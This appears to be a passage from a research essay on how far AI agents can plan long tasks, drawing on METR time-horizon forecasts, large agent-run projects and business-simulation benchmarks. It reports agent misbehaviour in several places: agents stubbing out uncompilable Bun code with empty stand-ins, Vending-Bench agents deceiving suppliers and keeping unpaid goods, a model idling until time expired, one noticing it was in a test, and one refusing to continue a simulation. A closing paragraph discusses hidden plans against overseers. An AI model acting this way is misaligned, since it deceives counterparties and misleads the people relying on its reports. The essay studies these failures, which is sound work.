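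Greenblatt's essay describes an expectation that was too high. Before 2025 he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon a little over a quarter as long. The first model in the table to exceed eight hours is Opus 4.6, six months later. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate. This was a fair reading of the data he had, but extrapolating from it gives forecasts that are too low. Starting from GPT-5, his historical doubling time of 210 days gives about 10 hours for November 2026, and his 2025 figure of 135 days gives about 24 hours.

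Cotra's forecasts are the most instructive because she made two within two months and explained both. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median), with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best measured model was then Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The long-run trend from there implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the recent acceleration was real. A four-month doubling time would have given about 46 hours.

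Opus 4.6 then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in March that she did not take the number literally, but that 24 hours was implausibly low with ten more months of progress to come. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours on the same kind of task. She had also been impressed by agents that had written a compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

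The reported horizon of a working week for November's best models is near the 80th percentile of her January forecast, so that forecast was too low. Her March forecast looks too high, because the trend line that reaches 200 hours in July 2027 passes through roughly 57 hours at the end of 2026, a little over half of what she expected. These comparisons are imprecise. The choice of tasks alone can change a measured horizon by a factor of two, so a true value of 100 hours is possible. Still, one noisy measurement had led her to raise her median more than fourfold, and the trend ended up about midway between her two forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

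*METR time horizons now 10x year*, from February 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. This is plausible because a company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can quickly multiply that share by ten, but one that already spends half cannot. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

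No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. The estimated doubling time of 3.6 months matches the tenfold yearly growth that the post described in February. So far, growth has been faster than forecast, though the forecast could still prove right in 2027. A fit across many releases would also take time to show a slowdown that had only just begun.

These misses look large in hours because growth is so fast that a timing error of a few months changes the forecast horizon by a factor of two or three. The timing errors themselves were fairly small. Horizons reached eight hours about six months later than the arguments Greenblatt described implied. On METR's November trend, they passed 24 hours in about August 2026, four or five months earlier than Cotra forecast, and would pass 100 hours around the end of March 2027, three months later than her revised forecast. The seven-month trend did much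 worse over a longer period because its growth rate was wrong, so the error grew with every doubling.

### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour working week, so the time horizon needs 5.6 more doublings to grow from a week to a year. The table shows how long that would take from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
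|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (fast end of METR's interval) | 12 | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | 20 | July 2028 |
| 4.9 months (slow end of METR's interval) | 28 | March 2029 |
| 7 months (the 2019–2025 trend) | 39 | early 2030 |

METR's interval covers uncertainty about the growth rate but not the chance that the rate will change, as it has before. The calculation also assumes that each doubling beyond 40 hours is about as hard as the one before. Nguyen and Fithian found roughly this pattern for tasks longer than 30 minutes, but they had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. If the pattern doesn't hold for longer tasks, the last few doublings could come much sooner or much later than the table suggests.

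The evidence to November 2026 supports a weak form of the gradual-arrival claim's first premise. No well-measured model has jumped several doublings ahead of its predecessors, and forecasters who extrapolated the recent trend were usually wrong by months. But the growth rate roughly doubled around 2024, and METR could not measure some of the strongest models of mid-2026 well enough to tell whether they fit the trend.

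Even smooth growth at the current rate would give people little time to learn from the failures of weak planners. Going from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon takes 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at METR's estimated rate. If horizons track planning ability, researchers would have those 13 months between the first agents that complete half of all month-long projects and the first that complete half of all year-long ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at that pace it would release about five models in 13 months. If a company found a worrying failure in one of them and needed six months to find the cause and retrain, it would by then be working with models whose time horizons were three times as long.

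## Can an agent finish long tasks without planning far ahead?

An agent can complete a long task by making one short decision after another, as long as something else takes the place of a long plan. A clear specification can fix the goal, and tests can catch errors as soon as they occur. The work may split into parts that take a few hours each, with notes to carry information between them, and fixing a mistake may only require redoing a step. Three of the largest AI projects of 2026 had all of these advantages, and their agents also did some planning, mostly over hours or days.

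### Who planned three large projects?

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026, AI agents ported its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is some 6,000 hours of work, far beyond any measured time horizon. Sumner now works at Anthropic, whose model did the port.

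In August, agents at Anthropic produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, and Anthropic announced the result in September.

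In October the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

| | Bun | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
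|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Sumner | An Anthropic researcher | Axiom's staff |
| Where did the main route come from? | Sumner, who chose a literal translation | Published proofs | Published proofs |
| Who divided the work? | Sumner, by file, compiler error and failing test | Mostly the agents, on a shared graph of theorems | Axiom's staff, at least at the start |
| What checked it? | The compiler, over a million test assertions and reviewer agents | Lean, with reviewer agents for the intermediate statements | Lean |

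People made the broadest decisions in all three projects. Sumner chose to port Bun all at once rather than in stages, and as literally as possible to keep the new program the same as the old one, leaving improvements for later. He called everything else "tactics". He then spent about three hours with an agent working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tested the method on three files. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

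The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had more freedom. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, although they sometimes told the agents which parts to work on soon. The agents wrote and proved the 29,511 intermediate theorems themselves.

Accounts of the third project differ on who divided the work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes a map of 108 milestones and calls it "the initial blueprint we gave the agents". A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), credits Axiom's AI system with splitting the proof into the 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Staff may have used the system to draft the blueprint. But if the agents were given the milestones at the start, the project is weak evidence that they could have divided such a large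 task themselves.

### What takes the place of a long plan?

An agent with a clear specification doesn't have to choose what is worth attempting. The old version of Bun defined what the new one had to do, including details nobody had written down. The Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was equally definite, and the published proof also supplied most of the large subgoals. Instructions for smaller steps were sometimes less clear. When Sumner asked the agents to get every part of Bun to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. He fixed this by telling the reviewer agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

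Quick, reliable tests remove the need to act on delayed and noisy feedback. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checks, it gets the whole job right about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). If a test catches every error immediately and the agent has three tries at each step, the chance of failing a step falls to one in a million, and the chance of finishing rises to 99.9%, even though the agent looks no further ahead. This calculation is too optimistic, because an agent that fails a step once is more likely to fail it again. It also assumes perfect tests, and if they miss a tenth of the errors, the chance of a flawless result is only about 36%.

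The Bun port worked much this way. After the agents translated the code, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents worked through them in parallel. In the first full run of the test suite, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were left. The tests still missed some mistakes. Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

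Splitting a long task into pieces reduces how far ahead an agent has to plan. Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years comes to about four hours for each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. An agent with a time horizon of a day or so could handle many pieces of that size without planning past the end of each one.

A separate effort to formalize parts of the classification of finite simple groups shows how much of a long proof can be split this way. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a system from a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University. One of its proofs rests on 30,298 statements, but the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before has only 458. If every statement took an hour, one worker would need 30,298 hours, while a large enough team would need 458. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the system only 4.2 times as fast.

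In November, Anthropic repeated the formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a team of 1,000 agents, up from dozens in the original run (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Formalizing the proof with the new model took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The new model was also stronger, so the extra agents probably account for only part of the speedup.

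Notes and summaries reduce the need for a model to stay coherent by itself. The first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The platform that solved the problem, built by DAPLab at Columbia University, keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which, and the agents used it to decide what to prove next. An agent that remembered nothing of the previous day could read the graph and carry on.

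*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) describes a ten-day project in which an agent reproduced a published machine learning result while a person checked in once a day. The agent's context reset 47 times, and each time it resumed from files that held its current state, its plan and the person's standing decisions. Before starting an experiment, it also wrote rules for when to stop, so it could later apply the decision without reconstructing the reasons. This was a single project, and the agent's coherence came largely from the scaffold. But the agent still had to judge what to write down, and a plan in a file can guide an agent for as long as one in its memory.

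Finally, allocating scarce resources well matters less when an agent can undo its mistakes. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, agents sharing a copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. Sumner banned those commands and restarted the work. The whole port used about $165,000 of computing at list prices, so mistakes cost money, but no single mistake could end the project. In the Fermat proof, failed early attempts supplied about 7% of the final code, not counting generated boilerplate.

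None of the projects needed a substitute for anticipating rivals, because none had any, although the agents did have to coordinate with one another.

### Planning the agents did themselves

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the August run, contains many small examples of planning. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but on the fourth day another agent traced its dependencies and found that it needed a theorem the project had estimated would take months. On the ninth day, an agent found an attractive new way to prove a lemma, saw that it required a tool the project didn't have yet, and returned to its original plan. On the tenth, an agent set aside a hard statement "rather than sink a night into it" and replaced it with a version that was easier to prove.

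These agents chose subgoals, weighed effort and gave up on approaches, which are all parts of strategic planning. But their time estimates were often far off. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening. A step that one agent had rated at "weeks" took another just over two hours. Errors this large would wreck the budget of a company that had hired staff or borrowed money based on the estimates. Here they probably did little harm, because an agent that finished early could take the next open theorem.

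The finished proof also has little overall design. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess it two weeks later, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Lean accepts a valid proof however repetitive it is, so the agents could succeed without organising the whole. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the record, so the record may show its planning at its best.

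Axiom's project required a different kind of replanning. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, the most serious in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The project changed its plan in response, finding another route and proving a new theorem along the way. But according to 虎嗅网, the group theorists Lyons and Solomon helped with the repair. The published accounts don't make clear how much of the new route the agents found.

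### Failures of execution and failures of planning

A planning failure occurs when a plan would not have worked even if the agent had carried it out perfectly. An execution failure occurs when the agent carries out a sound plan wrongly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that fit each kind. An agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data, which is a planning failure. Another agent, told never to touch the payments tables, later proposes deleting part of one because it has overlooked the instruction, which is better described as an execution failure.

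Agents can complete longer tasks just by executing more reliably, without planning further ahead. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn, it was given some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn.

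If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, it has a 50% chance of completing log(0.5)/log(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the horizon ten times as long, with no improvement in planning. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

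Wang, Bai and colleagues give planning a larger role. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task by the smallest number of actions that a perfect agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website, for instance, takes eight. The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways:

- **Depth.** They inserted extra steps that the agent could not skip, such as permission checks in an operating system or filters in a database query.
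- **Breadth.** They joined separate tasks into one job, mainly for web browsing and a simulated robot.

One study covered more than 3,100 runs with models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. Success stayed fairly steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came early for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, early mistakes that accumulated, and information lost through limited memory. Its labels agreed well with a person's on 40 test runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

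This is evidence that longer tasks test planning, but not that they test strategy. The study counts failing to re-sort a page of answers before looking for the most popular one as a planning error. The error categories also overlap, since an agent may plan badly because it has forgotten a constraint. Combining independent tasks also lowers the success rate, even if planning is no harder. An agent that completes each of four independent tasks 80% of the time will complete all four 41% of the time. By METR's definition, joining independent tasks doesn't make a longer task.

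Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents and identify where the errors began. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 24 runs it occurred while an agent was deciding what to do, and in 34 while an agent was carrying out an operation. But in 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy, so returning the agent to an earlier state would only have led it to repeat the mistake. An agent can make a bad decision while carrying out an operation, so failures of planning and execution are hard to separate in practice.

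The agents also revised their plans badly. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence of the error was available before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A compiler or Lean makes such evidence harder to ignore, because a step doesn't count as finished until the code compiles or the proof checks. That may help explain why agents can port a large program and still fail at much shorter jobs. The annotated runs were mostly attempts to answer research questions, typically in a few dozen steps or fewer, so they provide little direct evidence about projects that last for months.

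### What do longer tasks still demand?

METR counts work as long only when its parts depend on one another, so it can reply that its tasks are not chains of easy steps and that longer ones should require more planning.

Suppose an online shop's server crashes every night. An agent finds that the server is running out of memory and limits how much data it keeps. The crashes stop, but orders start to disappear. The agent discovers that a second program needed the data the server now throws away, so the right repair is to remove the limit and change the second program. To get there, the agent has to remember why it added the limit, understand how the two programs depend on each other, and give up a repair that seemed to work. An agent that treated each symptom separately would keep adding patches. If a task contains ten such surprises, an agent that can't revise its approach will almost certainly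 fail.

Dividing a task is also part of planning. To build the 458-level chain in the Tsinghua proof, the system had to work out which statements it needed and in what order. Sumner designed the loops for the Bun port and changed the instructions partway through. No person does this in METR's tests, so the agent or its scaffold has to organise the work. A 30-hour task in METR's suite can therefore be better evidence of planning than a 6,000-hour port.

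However, METR specifies its tasks clearly and scores them by computer, so the tasks keep some of the other advantages. The agent may have to write its own tests along the way, but it is clear what a correct result would be. The agent can usually test an idea within minutes and discard it if it fails. The surprises in the server example are hard to foresee, but each one appears soon after the change that caused it.

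A rising time horizon is therefore good evidence that agents are getting better at tracking dependencies, revising an approach when the feedback is clear, and staying coherent through a task that takes a person hours or days. It is weaker evidence that they are getting better at dividing up a large goal, because more reliable execution could explain part of the same growth. It is very weak evidence that they are getting better at choosing which goals to pursue, committing resources they can't recover, interpreting late and ambiguous results, or anticipating a rival, because METR's tasks rarely require these abilities. Business simulations test some of them more directly. A hidden plan of the kind that worries safety researchers would depend heavily on these abilities, because the agent would have no test for whether its overseers had become suspicious and might not get a second attempt if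 they caught it.

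## How well do models hold to a strategy in long simulations?

An agent running a simulated business has to commit money before it knows what will be profitable, interpret results that arrive weeks late, and deal with suppliers, clients or rivals whose interests differ from its own. By late 2026, the best models could run a simple simulated business for a year without losing track of what they were doing, which models from early 2025 often failed to do. The best models were still much less reliable at choosing a good strategy than at staying on track, and in the hardest simulation a fixed rule made more money than any of them.

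### A software company run for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a simulation that Princeton University researchers published in June 2026 and have since revised. It puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions and starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days, and a run ends early in bankruptcy if the cash falls below zero.

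Each week, the agent makes decisions by writing and running Python code. Its 34 tools let it set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, add server capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. It can search 19 database tables of orders, payments, cancellations and complaints, but it can't see what customers want. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality for any given price, and subscribes only if the product meets that minimum. There are 26 groups of customers, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover some of them.

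Most decisions have delayed effects. Suppose the agent cuts spending on customer support. Its costs fall at once, but complaints stay open longer, and some unhappy customers cancel when their next monthly bill arrives. The cancellations hurt the company's reputation, so later advertising brings in fewer people. By the time revenue drops, the agent may have changed its prices and the simulated economy may have changed too, which makes the cause hard to identify.

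The competitors in CEO-Bench are only a formula. From time to time, a rival's release raises the quality that customers expect, and the increase can be larger if the agent has made broad improvements that the rival can copy. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy. This competition hurts an agent that stops improving its product, and the task was much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it. But the formula doesn't plan, bluff or learn, so CEO-Bench tests very little of an agent's ability to outthink an opponent.

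The Princeton team ran 16 models three times each. The table gives a selection of the results in the revised paper.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $71,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
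| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | bankrupt by day 59 |
| Rule-based baseline | none | $15.8 million |

Only Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with. Nine other models reached day 500 at least once but lost most of their money, and four went bankrupt every time. The paper doesn't cover the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it may already understate what agents can do.

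The same model could do very well in one run and fail in another. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. The average survival times imply that Opus 4.8's failed run ended on day 134 and Fable 5's on day 385. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through a run but never finished one with more than $33,000. All the runs used the same random seed, which keeps much of the simulated luck the same, so these differences probably come mainly from the agents' decisions.

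Reporting only each model's best run hides this inconsistency. If a model avoids bankruptcy in only a third of its runs, at least one of three runs will avoid it about 70% of the time. The best run is reasonable evidence of what a model can do, but a poor guide to what a company's owner could expect from it.

The scores have also changed greatly between versions. On 30 June the financial news site 金融界, in *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), reported a best result of $47.1 million for Fable 5, almost four times the current figure. The Decoder's article on the early results, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, reported that the rule-based baseline beat nearly all the models, but in the revised paper it beats all of them. On their project web page, *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) noted that one of the three runs behind Fable 5's June figures had stopped because the model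 refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had sometimes stepped in during the other two.

### Why did a fixed rule win?

The baseline is a short program that doesn't use a language model. It offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes the prices. It targets one customer group and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group, plus $200 a day on general development. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising to the group. It adds server capacity as usage grows, and stops the optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates.

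This is a large, early bet. Without revenue, development and advertising alone would have used up the first $900,000 in a little over four months. Under the rule, the company keeps spending through the months when it looks as if it is failing, and it ends with $15.8 million.

The comparison favors the rule, though, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the seed the models faced and reported the best one, whereas the models had no practice runs. The rule also chooses its advertising channel from the simulator's table of what works for each group, while the models have to infer this from sales records. A person running the company for the first time might well do worse than the rule, and the paper includes no human players. Still, a plan simple enough to write in a paragraph could have made more money than any model did.

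The most successful models came closest to this plan. The paper reports that Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max, 19% for GLM 5.1 and 11% for Grok 4.20. These models finished in the same order. The baseline spent 97%. Good runs may therefore owe part of their success to a single insight about this simulator, that rivals find it hard to copy targeted improvements.

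Three other habits went with success when the researchers compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three of the weakest models:

- **Finding hidden information.** The two stronger models put more of their advertising money into the best channel for each group than the 20% that random choice would give. The weaker three did worse than random.
- **Forecasting.** Asked during the first four weeks to predict the company's cash four weeks ahead, the stronger models made much smaller errors.
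- **Planning for contingencies.** Their notes contained more plans of the form "if this happens, do that". The researchers measured this by counting the word "if", which is a crude method.

It isn't possible to tell which of these habits caused the success, because there are only five models and no experiment that changes one habit at a time. A model that is better at everything would show all of these habits.

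The three profitable models also followed different strategies. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base early, then let it fall to zero around the middle of the run and relied on its cash. Sol grew even faster and had wound the business down by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and was still revising its plans late in the run. The less successful Opus 4.7 followed a coherent but bad strategy, deciding early on to spend little and wait.

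When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period, every model they tried still lost money. They took this as a sign that models coordinate decisions poorly even towards a near goal. Another possibility is that a new company can't earn back its costs that quickly, as Fable 5's best run was down to about $626,000 on day 30. However, an agent that understood this could have spent very little. If agents fail at 50 days for the same reasons as at 500, being able to keep going for longer won't be enough to fix the problem.

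The scaffold also affects results. The standard scaffold erases everything at the start of each simulated week except the instructions and a memory file that the agent writes, so a strategy lasts only if the agent records it. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and Sol did worse in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day there. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering were the cause.

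### Learning which clients to trust

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) is simpler than CEO-Bench and makes one kind of failure easier to see. It gives an agent $200,000 and a startup to run for a simulated year. The agent earns money by accepting contracts from clients and assigning employees to the work. Each completed contract raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it, so the agent has to find better-paid work over time. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee.

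About a third of the contracts come from clients who cheat. They offer attractive fees, then increase the work after the agent has accepted, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The simulator never identifies these clients, so the agent has to notice that their contracts keep failing. It also has to record this in its notepad, because its scaffold otherwise keeps only the last 20 turns of conversation.

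The researchers ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the cost, and GPT-5.4 with over $1 million. Two other models made a profit on average, and seven lost money. Strong and weak models diverged within about 60 simulated days. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early, and the clients' growing trust cut the work needed for later contracts by up to half. That left time for more contracts, which built more trust.

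Failing to detect dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Half the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random, apparently because the fees were high. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent's notes never mentioned avoiding any client. The other main failures were giving work to the wrong employees and taking on too many contracts at once.

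Notepad use was the best predictor of success in YC-Bench, so the benchmark is partly a test of bookkeeping. An agent that tallied each client's failures and checked the tally before signing would avoid the most common cause of bankruptcy. This fits the finding by Wang, Wen and colleagues that agents often have evidence of an error and don't act on it. But to know which failures to tally, an agent must already suspect that the clients are at fault rather than its own planning.

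In both simulations, committing early to a few customers and staying with them worked well. It is unclear whether this is true of business in general or whether both sets of designers happened to build it in.

### From breakdowns to bargaining

The best evidence that agents have become more coherent comes from an easier business. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents as business managers, released Vending-Bench, in which an agent stocks and prices a simulated vending machine. He and colleagues report that in the original results, all the models fell into loops of failure from which they rarely recovered, and some invented facts or sent legal threats. A later summary of the test, *Vending-Bench* (2026), says that each decision is trivial and that the difficulty is reasoning consistently over a very long run. It reports a human result of $844 over 67 days.

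Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine business and scores it by its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent searches for suppliers, orders by email and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to exploit it or switch the goods, even reliable ones can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

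In late November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average balance of $5,478. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 over five runs, give or take about $1,100, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of deterioration, and that they get good prices by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers. Coherence no longer limits the leaders here, but they could still make much better decisions. A rough estimate of the best possible balance is $63,000, about four times Astra's result.

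Newer models don't always do better. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. In November Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. On the September list, 12th place would have meant a balance of around $8,000. Fable 5.2 realised that it was in a test and recalled from the published paper how the simulator calculates sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also bargained weakly and missed wholesale discounts by placing small orders. If its suspicions made it cautious, its score is weaker evidence of how it would run a real business.

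High scores can also mislead because language models play the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might tell a wholesaler that it will soon be ordering for 50 machines and ask for the corresponding discount. A real wholesaler might want a deposit, or withdraw the discount if the orders never came, but a simulated one may just agree. This would reward the agent for persuading another language model, which is a different skill from building a business.

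Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the agents deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. It isn't clear how much these tactics added to the scores. Still, Grok's policy is a small example of an agent following a dishonest plan consistently, in a setting where getting caught has minor consequences.

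### Playing against other agents, and with real money

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, and each tries to earn the most for itself. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate. These agents can plan their responses to rivals, whereas the competitor in CEO-Bench responds to the agent by a fixed formula. The table compares the September 2026 results of three models playing alone and against one another.

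| Model | Alone (six runs) | Arena (four games) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

GPT-6 Sol, already the best model at running a machine by itself, won three of the four arena games, so the arena provides little evidence of a separate skill at anticipating opponents. Competition cost every model money, but it cost Opus 5.5 the least, which moved it just ahead of Grok 4.7. Four games are too few to show that Opus 5.5 handles rivals better.

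Andon Labs has also tried replacing the simulated customers with real ones. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test, begun on 30 November 2026, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. Based on the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the average loss was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, having spent very little. Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales between them.

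Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so this result is almost no evidence about long-term strategy. It does show that any test scored on profit over a short period can rank an agent that hardly tries above one that is building a business.

### Can agents budget their own time?

An agent carrying out a long plan also has to decide how much time to spend on each part. In *AgentTime* (October 2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested a basic form of this ability. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and told agents how long to work on each, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

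GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable's working time depended mostly on its estimate of how long the task needed. On the longest requests, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about a third of the requested time. It adjusted its working time much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. The differences persisted when the researchers swapped Fable's and Astra's scaffolds, so they come mainly from the models.

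An agent can run for its full allotted time without using that time well. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers examined closely, Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was up. Judged by length alone, these runs look like hours of sustained effort. Conversely, an agent that stops after 20 minutes because the work is done has disobeyed an instruction, but it hasn't necessarily planned badly.

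Agents also tended to overestimate how long a task would take them, whereas people usually underestimate. The overestimates match the record of the Fermat proof, where agents finished a step estimated to take weeks in a couple of hours. In a business, such estimates would lead an agent to turn down work it could have completed.

### Do the scores rise with time horizons?

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a person could play through a simulated year in far less than a year because nobody has to wait for the deliveries. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko included YC-Bench among their tasks and asked for runs of between 8 minutes and about two hours. The length of a simulation is therefore not a time horizon, and the only way to connect the two measures is to check whether models that do well on one also do well on the other.

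Vending-Bench 2 allows a rough comparison, since five of its models have METR estimates.

| Model | METR 50% time horizon | Vending-Bench 2 balance | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | $1,999 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | $4,967 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h, counting cheating as failure | $9,619 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | $8,018 | September 2026 |
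| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 h | $15,515 | September 2026 |

Task horizon and final balance rise together, with no sign of a sudden jump. From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about 4.4 times and the balance rose by $13,516, or roughly $3,000 per doubling. On Andon Labs' own trend line, the best score rises by $822 a month, which is also about $3,000 over the 3.6 months that METR estimates for a doubling.

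Task horizons are growing exponentially, while the best vending balance is growing linearly. If both trends continued, horizons would reach a working year in July 2028, when the best balance would be about $33,600, a little over half the estimated optimum. Nobody has measured how hard the later dollars are to earn, so it is unclear whether this would mean that strategy is lagging behind.

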